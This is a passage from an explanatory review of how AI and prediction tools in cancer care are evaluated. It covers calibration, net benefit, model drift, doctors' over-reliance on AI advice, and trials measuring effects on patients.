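Doctors who order the commercial test get both a risk of metastasis and a result on hormone therapy. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports how 200 Australian men and their doctors used these results. Before the test, 74 of the men had decided with their doctors to have hormone therapy, and 52 of them decided against it afterwards. Only 3 of the other 126 switched to having it.

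Thirty men tested positive, but 17 of them did not receive hormone therapy. Of the positive men, 12 of the 13 with a 10-year metastasis risk below 3% decided against it, while 12 of the 17 with a risk between 3 and 10% accepted it.

The men with a positive result who declined hormone therapy had a median risk of 2.5%. If the therapy cut that by two thirds, as the hazard ratio of 0.34 suggests, their risk would fall by about 1.7 percentage points. Those who accepted had a median risk of 5.1%, which would fall by about 3.4 points. Some men may reasonably decide that a 1.7-point reduction is not worth months of side effects.

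These gains may be underestimated, though, because the risk estimates come from models trained on trial patients, many of whom received hormone therapy. The risk without it could be higher than the report states. The study also had no control group, its organisers worked in partnership with Artera, and it has not yet reported the men's outcomes.

### Discrimination, calibration and net benefit

Papers on prediction models usually report discrimination first, meaning how well the model ranks patients by risk. The common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The ArteraAI test had an AUC of 0.83 for metastasis within five years, compared with 0.72 for the NCCN's risk groups, according to Urology Times (2024).

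AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every patient's predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged but make the calibration badly off. Calibration can also fail in one group of patients while looking fine overall. In the FDA study, 9.0% of African American men in the low-risk category developed metastases, compared with 2.9% of other men. The study included only 72 African American men, so the 9.0% is very imprecise, but a doctor could not assume that "low" meant the same for both groups.

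External validation means testing a model on patients whose data were not used to build it. Researchers did this for the ArteraAI test in the CHHiP trial, where it ranked men by risk of recurrence and metastasis better than the NCCN groups did, according to CancerNetwork (2026). This result is prognostic in the terms used here, although the article calls the test "predictive" of metastases.

Hospitals sometimes adopt a model before anyone has independently validated it. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* tested a commercial model on 1,399 patients with metastatic cancer. Various medical centres were already using the model, but the researchers knew of no earlier independent validation.

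Neither AUC nor calibration takes into account how bad it is to miss a relapse compared with treating someone unnecessarily. Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006, does. The doctor first chooses a threshold *p*, the lowest risk at which they would treat:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

A true positive is a patient above the threshold who would relapse without treatment, and a false positive is one above it who would not. With a threshold of 30%, the weight is 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43, so preventing one relapse is worth about 2.3 unnecessary treatments. For the 200 patients in the invented example:

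| Who gets the drug | True positives | False positives | Net benefit | Recurrences prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High-risk group | 40 | 60 | 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.43 = 0.07 | 4 |
| Lower-risk group | 20 | 80 | 0.10 − 0.40 × 0.43 = −0.07 | 10 |
| Everyone | 60 | 140 | 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.43 = 0 | 14 |

Net benefit favours treating the high-risk group, even though the drug does less good there, because the formula counts treating a patient as a success if they would have relapsed without the drug, whether or not the drug would have prevented the relapse. The measure therefore works best when treatment lowers everyone's risk by a similar proportion.

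With data from a randomised trial, researchers can count prevented recurrences instead. If patients would accept the drug's side effects for a reduction in risk of at least 5 percentage points, treating the high-risk group scores 4/200 − (100/200 × 0.05) = −0.005, and treating the lower-risk group scores 10/200 − (100/200 × 0.05) = 0.025. Treating the lower-risk group now correctly ranks higher.

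### Forecasts that come true because doctors act on them

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a hospital that checks whether a model's forecasts hold up in use can still miss that the model is harmful.

In one example, a hospital wants to give fewer patients palliative radiotherapy near the end of life because of its side effects. It uses past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the treatment would have helped these patients.

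With made-up numbers, for 100 patients of each kind:

| Policy | Slow-growing, alive at six months | Fast-growing, alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone (the old records) | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

When a model makes only two different forecasts, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better forecast and the share of patients who died who had the worse one. Under the old policy, both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 60%. Under the new policy, the shares are 60 of 80 survivors and 80 of 120 deaths, so the AUC rises to 71% even though 20 more patients have died.

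A calibration check would reveal a change here, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But calibration also fails when a model helps patients. If doctors use forecasts to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, fewer of them relapse than the model predicted. The model's AUC can fall too, so a hospital that judged it by accuracy might withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, either doctors treated the same patients as before or they changed treatment only where it made no difference.

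The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. Real clinics are more complicated, so it is hard to say how often this happens, but the basic conditions for it are common. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score, which doctors use in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. They do not claim that the score has harmed anyone, but its accuracy could not rule out harm. They recommend trials that randomly assign clinicians to work with or without a model and compare their patients' outcomes.

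### Drift in a mortality model

A model can also get worse because the conditions it is used in change, which researchers call drift. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, measured this in a model that a large US cancer centre uses to prompt conversations about patients' wishes. The model estimates the risk of death within 180 days from 159 items in the patient's record and flags patients whose risk is 10% or more.

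The researchers compared 237,336 appointments from before and during the pandemic. The model's false negative rate, the share of deaths it failed to flag, rose from 41.0% before the pandemic to 57.5% in the second half of 2020. It flagged patients as high risk at 28.2% of appointments, down from 34.7%, although overall mortality was similar.

Missing blood tests probably explain part of this. The share of appointments with no recent tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In late 2020, the model's average predicted risk was 1.5% for those appointments, compared with 14.0% for the others. Patients without recent tests were probably fairly well before the pandemic, but during it some had no tests because they were staying at home.

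The journal version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not decline markedly. A small drop in scores can push many patients below the fixed 10% cut-off while barely changing their ranking, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC could have missed the problem.

*Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a lung cancer model that did not drift this way. In patients from a later period, it stayed well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.840. The model uses only information available at diagnosis, so changes in how often patients have follow-up tests should affect it less.

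Drift in a treatment effect is harder to detect than drift in risk, which a hospital can check by counting how many of its "low-risk" men develop metastases. The men in RTOG 9408 had lower doses of radiation than many men get today, and Wegener and colleagues note that hormones may add less benefit at higher doses. A hospital can't easily tell from its own records whether hormones still help "positive" men as much as they did in the trial, because its doctors now use the test result to decide who gets hormones.

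## Experiments on doctors who receive machine advice

To learn whether treatment software improves decisions, researchers must count how often doctors accept its correct advice and how often they accept its wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how people in general use AI assistance, defines rates for two kinds of mistake, using only cases where a person's first answer differs from the machine's. Over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of correct suggestions the person does not switch to.

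Suppose Dr Adams and Dr Brown each disagree with a program in 50 cases, and the program is right in 30 of them and wrong in 20. Dr Adams switches to the program's answer in 18 of the cases where it is right and 8 where it is wrong. Dr Brown switches in 26 of the cases where it is right and none where it is wrong. Counting changed decisions would not distinguish the two doctors, because each changed 26. Their over-reliance rates, meaning the share of the program's wrong answers that each accepted, are 40% for Dr Adams and zero for Dr Brown.

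### Radiation doses before and after ARCliDS's advice

ARCliDS is a research system that uses reinforcement learning to recommend radiation doses. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how it influenced physicians and residents from institutions in two US states. Nine of these doctors assessed the same eight lung cancer patients, and eight assessed the same nine liver cancer patients, giving 72 evaluations for each disease. The patients came from past trials, and for each one the doctor had to set the daily dose for the rest of a course of radiotherapy already under way.

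The doctor first saw the clinical details, scans and treatment plan, and entered a dose without help. The software then locked that answer and showed ARCliDS's recommendation, along with a graph of the estimated chances of tumour control and of complications at other doses. The doctor entered a dose again while the first was hidden.

| | Lung | Liver |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 41 of 72 (57%) | 34 of 72 (47%) |
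| Range across doctors | 0 to 100% | 22 to 67% |
| Main direction of the changes | Higher dose (76%) | Lower dose (74%) |
| Correlation between the change and the initial gap to ARCliDS | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Agreement between doctors, before and after advice | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.20 |

The intraclass correlation in the last row would be 1 if all the doctors gave each patient the same dose. It rose for both diseases but stayed low, and the estimates are imprecise. For lung cancer, the confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.43 before the advice and from 0.04 to 0.58 after it.

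Most changes went towards ARCliDS's dose, although the correlations probably overstate its influence. The change is the doctor's second dose minus the first, and the initial gap is ARCliDS's dose minus the same first dose, which creates some correlation automatically. If the first doses, second doses and recommendations were three unrelated lists of random numbers with the same spread, the correlation would still be about 0.5. The doctors' second doses were not random, so the automatic part is probably smaller. The study had no comparison group that entered a second dose without advice, so it can't show how much doctors would have changed their doses anyway.

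Two doctors changed no doses in the lung cases. One of them explained that several major trials had found no benefit from higher doses. The same doctor was more receptive in liver cancer, and lowered one patient's dose from 7 gray to 4 after ARCliDS recommended 4.2. The other doctor gave ARCliDS the top trust rating for every lung patient despite never changing a dose, so a hospital that surveyed its doctors about trust could misjudge how they use a system.

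### Why closer agreement is not greater accuracy

Software advice can make doctors agree more closely while moving them further from the right answer. Suppose the best dose for a patient is 2.0 gray, and three doctors choose 1.8, 2.0 and 2.4. The software recommends 2.8, and each doctor moves halfway towards it, to 2.3, 2.4 and 2.6. The gap between the highest and lowest dose halves, from 0.6 to 0.3 gray, but the average error more than doubles, from 0.2 to 0.43. If the software had recommended 2.0, the gap would also have halved, but the average error would have fallen to 0.1.

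Each past patient had received only one dose, so Niraula and colleagues had no correct doses to compare with the doctors' changed decisions. They scored those decisions by multiplying ARCliDS's own estimates of the chance of tumour control and the chance of avoiding complications. The same formula is at the core of ARCliDS's reward, so doctors who moved towards its advice should have scored better even if the estimates were wrong.

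Even on this favourable test, the average score rose by only 0.0011 in lung cancer and 0.0059 in liver cancer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median change in lung cancer was slightly negative, so at least half of the changed decisions scored worse than before. Niraula and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as an improvement because a few decisions gained a lot, but the evidence for this is weak, particularly in lung cancer.

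The paper also compares ARCliDS alone with past decisions. In lung cancer, it reproduced 36% of the decisions that had turned out well and improved on 74% of those that had turned out badly. In liver cancer, the figures were 50% and 30%. But the developers judged improvement by a rule based on the biology of radiation, because the patients had never received the recommended doses.

The liver estimates are a particular concern because the model had only four failures to learn from. Treatment had controlled the tumour in the other 95 of the 99 patients in the data. The model therefore forecast a high chance of control for everyone, and the forecast barely changed with the dose. This makes a lower dose look almost free of risk, and three quarters of the changed liver decisions lowered the dose. If the model underestimates how much the dose matters, the doctors were converging on too little treatment.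 The test patients also came from ARCliDS's training data, so its forecasts were probably more accurate than they would be for new patients.

The ASCO Post's *AI May Boost Efficacy of Cancer Care* reported that physicians "may need to place more trust in the technology" for it to work better. The experiment doesn't show whether doctors who trusted ARCliDS chose better doses, so it can't support advice to trust it more or to trust it less. Niraula and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, but to detect it they would have needed to know which recommendations were wrong.

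*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review, describes a tumour board that reconsidered stage II colon cancer cases where it had disagreed with an AI system. When the board could see the system's output, it changed about half of its recommendations, but we can't tell from this whether the new recommendations were better.

### Wrong advice in mammography and diagnosis

Experiments in diagnosis can measure over-reliance more directly, because researchers can choose cases with known answers and plant errors in the machine's advice. They test how doctors respond to incorrect advice, but not how doctors choose treatments.

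*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

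The readings had no consequences for patients, and the advice was wrong far more often than advice from products on the market, so the size of the drop may differ in a clinic. The experiment also had no unaided readings, so it is hard to tell how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy to well below the unaided level.

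A system's omissions can also mislead doctors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The equivalent in oncology would be a treatment plan that leaves out a suitable drug or a needed test.

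*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

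Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. An optional tool in a hospital could therefore influence most decisions.

People also over-rely on advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. A confident colleague at a tumour board can do the same harm, although one piece of software may give the same wrong advice to many hospitals.

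Clinicians may not learn to distrust a faulty system by using it. DHInsights reports a July 2026 experiment in which medical professionals judged a treatment for a fictitious disease after an AI had wrongly sorted patients into those likely and unlikely to respond. The participants tended to keep trusting the AI even when the patients' results contradicted it. Oncologists usually get much slower and less clear feedback. A relapse may come two years after treatment, and it rarely shows whether another drug would have prevented it.

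### The error rate at which advice does harm

A tool can be wrong fairly often and still help, provided that its correct advice adds more than its wrong advice takes away. Let *U* be the doctors' unaided accuracy, *C* their accuracy with correct advice, *W* their accuracy with wrong advice, and *e* the share of suggestions that are wrong. Then:

accuracy with the tool = (1 − e) × C + e × W

The tool breaks even when this equals *U*, which happens at:

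e = (C − U) / (C − W)

Very experienced radiologists were accurate in 82.3% of cases when the advice was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong, a difference of 36.8 percentage points. Their accuracy without advice is unknown. If we assume that correct advice adds 10 percentage points, their unaided accuracy would be 72.3%, and they would do better without the tool if more than 27% (10 / 36.8) of its suggestions were wrong.

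It is tempting to treat the whole drop of 36.8 points as the cost of wrong advice relative to no advice. That would give 10 / (10 + 36.8), or about 21%, but it counts the benefit of correct advice twice, since the drop starts from the accuracy that correct advice had already raised. The same calculation for the other radiologists gives:

| Experience | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Break-even if correct advice adds 5 points | Break-even if it adds 10 points |
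|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 8% | 17% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 9% | 18% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 14% | 27% |

If all doctors gain equally from correct advice, the least experienced can tolerate the fewest errors in it. But they may gain more than experts, which would let them tolerate more errors. In the ChatGPT trial, the adjusted loss in correct diagnoses was 18.3 points across all six cases. If the loss came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 37 points in those cases, close to the drop among very experienced radiologists.

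None of these percentages is a safety limit for cancer software, because the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. A wrong suggestion might lead to a dangerous drug, while a correct one might only add a useful test. If mistakes caused by the tool do twice as much harm as the mistakes it prevents, the break-even rate for very experienced readers falls from 27% to 16%. The senior board members in Ankara rated about the same share of Gemini's plans risky or harmful, but nobody knows how many of those plans an oncologist would have followed.

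The formula also assumes that doctors respond to wrong advice the same way no matter how often it occurs. They may become more careful after seeing several obvious mistakes, or less careful if the tool is nearly always right.

### Sepsis doctors who improved on poor advice

A newer experiment on treatment decisions shows that frequent errors in AI advice need not make doctors' decisions worse. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 US critical care physicians. The doctors had to choose a combination of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers could score these decisions because five experts had already rated every possible choice in the study's six difficult cases.

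Doctors chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time unaided and 56.3% of the time with a single AI recommendation, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. The advice was therefore suboptimal about two thirds of the time, far above any break-even rate in the table, but there was no sign that it made the doctors' choices worse.

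Of the doctors who saw the AI's recommendation, 26.8% chose exactly the recommended plan, compared with 8.0% of unaided doctors. The increase was similar for good and poor advice, which looks like over-reliance. But when the advice was poor, many doctors chose a plan one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid or a different drug level, and these plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. A few participants wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

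The explanation depends partly on whether the doctor is choosing an amount or choosing between treatments. If the AI recommends slightly too much fluid, a doctor can correct it by giving a little less. Radiation doses could work the same way. But an oncologist choosing between chemotherapy and immunotherapy can't make a small adjustment, and may have to reject the suggestion completely to choose the right treatment.

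The experiment also shows that average performance can be misleading. In the records of 6,928 earlier patients, the AI's recommendations appeared better overall than the treating doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, where doctors are most likely to want advice.

### Correct advice that goes unused

Under-reliance is harder to demonstrate than it seems. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez's summary, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These scores make it look as though the doctors ignored a lot of good advice.

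Some doctors may have rejected a correct suggestion, but others may never have received one, because a narrow question can get a narrow answer. Goh and colleagues proposed both explanations, along with the possibility that doctors stuck to their first impressions, but the trial did not test any of these explanations.

The results were better for decisions about what to do next. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five general medical cases, deciding on treatment and testing as new information arrived. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those with only conventional resources such as web searches and medical references scored 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The trial therefore found no evidence that the doctors improved on the model's answers, though the comparison is too imprecise to rule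 out a difference of several points either way.

The scoring favoured thorough answers, because doctors gained points for correct items and lost none for wrong ones. Adjusting for answer length reduced the advantage of having GPT-4 from 6.5 to 3.7 points. A separate rating of possible harm is somewhat reassuring, as 7.7% of the answers with GPT-4 could have caused severe harm, compared with 7.5% without it. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent almost two minutes longer on each case, which may be practical for one difficult patient but not for every patient at a tumour board.

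Oncologists can reject a machine's advice without under-relying on it. One doctor refused all of ARCliDS's lung doses for a reason based on trials, and the experiment did not show that the reason was wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to require doctors to record their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, as ARCliDS's evaluators did. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) review earlier research on this approach and report that it can reduce acceptance of AI advice whether or not the advice is correct. Users also tend to find such systems less useful.

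Suppose that deciding before seeing the advice halves the effect of both good and bad advice on the very experienced radiologists. By the break-even formula, the tool's benefit at an error rate of 10% then shrinks from 6.3 percentage points to 3.2, and its harm at 40% shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.4. The break-even error rate stays at 27%. Deciding first is therefore worthwhile when a hospital doesn't yet know how often a tool is wrong, but it loses part of the benefit of a good one. It also lets the hospital see which decisions changed, which would otherwise go unrecorded.

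Other designs give less direct advice and leave more of the reasoning to the doctor. In the sepsis experiment, some doctors saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. The first group chose optimal treatments 47.9% of the time and the second group 42.9%, no better than unaided doctors. Participants complained about conflicting suggestions and being told what not to do.

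Mastrianni and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with 35 trauma care providers, who had limited time to decide whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants made significantly better decisions when they saw a summary of the patient's information with a recommendation, even though some recommendations were deliberately wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the difference between the two displays was not significant either. The recommendation came at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view, so they often used it as a check. Neither experiment shows that a direct recommendation would be best for choosing cancer drugs.

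### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Experiments reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues give mixed results on whether explanations help doctors spot bad advice. In some, explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, and in others they increased it. The effect seems to depend on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task, since people have more reason to study an explanation when the decision is hard.

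Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory reasons for the same output. Such an explanation can make the advice more persuasive without making errors easier to find. Doctors can, however, check references to guidelines or trials, although the Brazilian breast cancer study showed that checking them is slow.

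Displaying uncertainty has a similar weakness if the uncertainty estimate is wrong. ARCliDS showed the average recommendation of five models and how much the models' recommendations differed. Models trained on the same few patients can agree closely and still make the same mistake. Some doctors commented on how small the error bars were. The study had no version without this display, so it can't show whether the display affected anyone's decisions.

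The best evidence for a remedy comes from a later trial by the Pakistani group. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the suggestions contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw a traffic-light rating of each suggestion and ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

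The rating came from three language models of different families. It should work well for errors that researchers have planted in one model's answer, but it may work less well for mistakes that models share, such as those on the ODBB questions that none of the nine models got right. In such cases, a green light could make a wrong treatment look safer. The trial also combined the rating with the benchmark figure, so it can't show which of them helped.

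### Training and experience

The trial in which physicians still followed planted errors after a 20-hour course shows that a course of this kind is not enough protection. It does not prove that training fails, as is sometimes claimed, because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. The doctors might have done even worse without the course.

Clinical experience seems to help in some settings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions with 20 radiology residents, a higher level of training reduced the odds of automation bias by about 90%, although the study is too small for that figure to be reliable. In an endoscopy study that Niraula and colleagues cite, however, non-experts gained more accuracy from the AI, and experts were less able to tell good advice from bad. A hospital therefore can't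 assume that its senior oncologists will catch errors in AI advice.

### Loss of skill

All of these remedies rely on a doctor who can still judge the case without the machine. Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, which was of colonoscopy. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI to help endoscopists find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

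The 19 endoscopists were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the decline. But the researchers did not assign procedures to the two periods at random, and differences between the patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the decline. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last. Detection can improve while the AI is switched on. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

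Skill at choosing treatments may not fade at the same rate as skill at finding growths on a screen, because it depends more on knowledge and weighing risks than on attention. Trainees may be the greater concern in oncology. Unlike an oncologist who has planned treatment for hundreds of patients, a doctor who has always started from the software's suggestion may have nothing to compare it with.

Doctors who decide before seeing the machine's advice practise on every case, which may help them keep their skills, but the little evidence available is not encouraging. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public made decisions about nutrition. Those who received AI explanations without a recommendation learned more than those without AI. Those who decided first and then saw a recommendation showed no learning gains.

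## Trials in patient care

Experiments on written cases can show whether advice changes a doctor's decision, but researchers have to follow real patients to find out whether those patients do better. Researchers can measure process outcomes, such as whether doctors followed the guideline, how long the work took and what it cost, and health outcomes, such as pain, complications and survival. Most studies rely on process outcomes because they change sooner and are easier to count.

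*The Effect of Higher Level Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Oncology* (Klarenbeek, Weekenstroo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed controlled studies from 2000 to 2019 of software that applied guidelines, calculated risks or learned from data. It found nine studies with 7,985 patients, most of whom had breast or lung cancer. The process results were mostly good. In three breast cancer studies, guideline adherence rose by 9.3 to 24.1%. Software for follow-up after colorectal cancer cut a clinician's work from 64 to 23 minutes per patient per year. None of the studies found a significant difference in health outcomes.

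This is weaker evidence against the software than it seems. Only two of the studies directly tested whether it improved patients' health, and both measured pain. Four others tested whether doctors could do less without causing harm. In one, doctors gave fewer lung cancer patients injections that boost white blood cells during chemotherapy, and the rate of fevers linked to low white cell counts did not change significantly. The researchers were hoping for no difference, although the study could have missed a real harm. The review therefore shows that nobody had demonstrated a health gain by 2019, but there may have been one.

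The process gains are uncertain too. Klarenbeek and colleagues rated the risk of bias as critical in six of the nine studies and serious in the other three. They also describe an evaluation of OncoDoc2, a system that tumour boards navigate by entering the patient's details. Boards followed the guideline in 94.2% of decisions when they navigated the system correctly, 80.0% when they made mistakes navigating it and 90.2% when they did not use it. Mistakes were slightly more common than correct use, so average adherence with the system was about 87%, lower than without it. Boards may have skipped the software in easy cases, which could explain the difference. But a trial that records only whether a board had the software could miss the effect of navigation mistakes.

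### Guideline adherence as a substitute for health outcomes

If following guidelines helps patients live longer, a tool that raises adherence probably does some good, even if nobody has measured the tool's effect on survival. *Clinical Practice Guidelines Adherence and the Impact on Health Outcomes in Oncology* (Ismaila, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 studies. Patients whose treatment followed the guideline died at a rate about a third lower than other patients (hazard ratio 0.64, confidence interval 0.59 to 0.70).

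Of the 75 studies, 66 used old records, so they are open to confounding by indication, since doctors often depart from guidelines when a patient is frail. Following a guideline can also do harm. In one study of rectal cancer patients in their eighties, 66% of those treated according to the guideline had complications, compared with 34% of the others.

Studies that compare all patients from before and after a guideline was introduced avoid part of this problem, because they don't sort patients by the treatment they received. The review includes five such studies. The two in endometrial cancer found no significant improvement in survival, although doctors in one of them used the recommended treatment more often. The other three had favourable results, but other aspects of care may also have improved over the same years. Ismaila and colleagues rate the certainty of the overall evidence as low.

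A trial of a lung cancer tool shows that adherence is also a poor measure when the guideline's advice is debatable. In *Evaluation of a National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guidelines–Based Decision Support Tool*, Wu, Lazar and colleagues (2020) gave 76 patients in San Francisco a website that showed the NCCN guideline's treatment options. A research coordinator helped each patient enter their stage and test results, then brought the tool to the consultation on a laptop. The researchers used six measures of good care from the guideline to compare these patients with 157 whom the same group of doctors had seen in the eight months before the trial.

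Two measures changed significantly. Doctors recorded advice on giving up smoking for 4 of 5 smokers in the trial, compared with 1 of 24 before it. None of 7 patients with early-stage cancer had chemotherapy after surgery, compared with 7 of 11 before.

The researchers had listed chemotherapy after surgery as a mark of good care, so the second result is a decline by their measure. Yet the paper describes both results as improvements. It notes that the benefit of chemotherapy at this stage is controversial, perhaps 4 to 5 percentage points in five-year survival, and some well-informed patients may reasonably decline it. But if that explains the result, it is evidence of better-informed choices and can't also count as better adherence.

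These numbers are too small to support more than tentative conclusions. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the two groups differed in how advanced their cancers were. A coordinator who sits in on the consultation may also prompt a doctor to mention smoking, even without a website.

Patients' uncertainty about their decision fell from a median of 45 to 25 on a 100-point scale after the consultation. The earlier patients did not fill in this questionnaire, so the effect of an ordinary consultation on this uncertainty is unknown. The researchers had planned to enroll at least 250 patients, but never enrolled more than five or six a month and closed the trial after two and a half years.

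### Models that select patients for extra attention

Two randomized trials tested models that identify high-risk patients. Neither model suggests a cancer treatment, but the trials show what researchers can measure in a working oncology clinic.

The first, SHIELD-RT, took place at Duke University in North Carolina in the first half of 2019 (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2022, *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic*). Each week, the researchers ran a model on the records of patients who had just started outpatient radiotherapy. If a patient's predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital admission was above 10%, they randomly assigned the patient to either the usual weekly check-up or two check-ups a week. Of these high-risk patients, 22.3% of those with usual care had an emergency visit or admission, compared with 12.3% of those with the extra check-up. About ten high-risk patients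 would therefore need the extra check-ups for one of them to avoid an emergency visit or admission.

The check-ups had a large effect on an outcome that matters to patients. But because the model had classed everyone in both groups as high-risk, the trial can't show whether it chose patients better than a doctor would have. Testing that would require comparing patients chosen by the model with patients chosen by doctors. The researchers also registered the trial only after it had ended, which makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that they chose the main outcome in advance.

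The extra check-ups took a median of five minutes each. Clinicians completed 444 of the 557 planned, which adds up to roughly 37 hours. Running the model took about 160 hours over 25 weeks. Each week, a medical physics resident spent about 5 hours extracting data, partly because the hospital's software labelled new courses of treatment inconsistently, and the lead investigator spent another 1.5 hours. A hospital could automate much of this work, but a trial that counted only the clinicians' time would underestimate the staff time the system required.

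The second trial used predictions of death to prompt doctors to talk with patients about their goals and wishes. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reported the first 16 weeks, and *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported all 40. The trial covered 20,506 patients at nine clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which all the clinics started without the intervention and adopted it in random order until every clinic had it.

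Clinicians received a weekly email that compared their record of such talks with their colleagues', along with a list of upcoming patients whose predicted risk of dying within 180 days was at least 10%. On the morning of the visit they also got a text message, unless they had opted out. In the table, the last four rows cover only patients who died:

| Outcome | Without the intervention | With it | Adjusted odds ratio (confidence interval) |
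|---|---|---|---|
| Talk recorded, per visit by a high-risk patient | 3.4% | 13.5% | 2.62 (1.84 to 3.72) |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57) |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% | 1.04 (0.54 to 1.98) |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% | 1.72 (0.70 to 4.24) |
| Enrolment in a hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.42 (0.78 to 2.59) |

The talks clearly became more common. Among patients who died, the share with a recorded talk rose from 19.5% to 31.4%. Manz and colleagues did not measure mood or quality of life, the main health outcomes such talks might improve.

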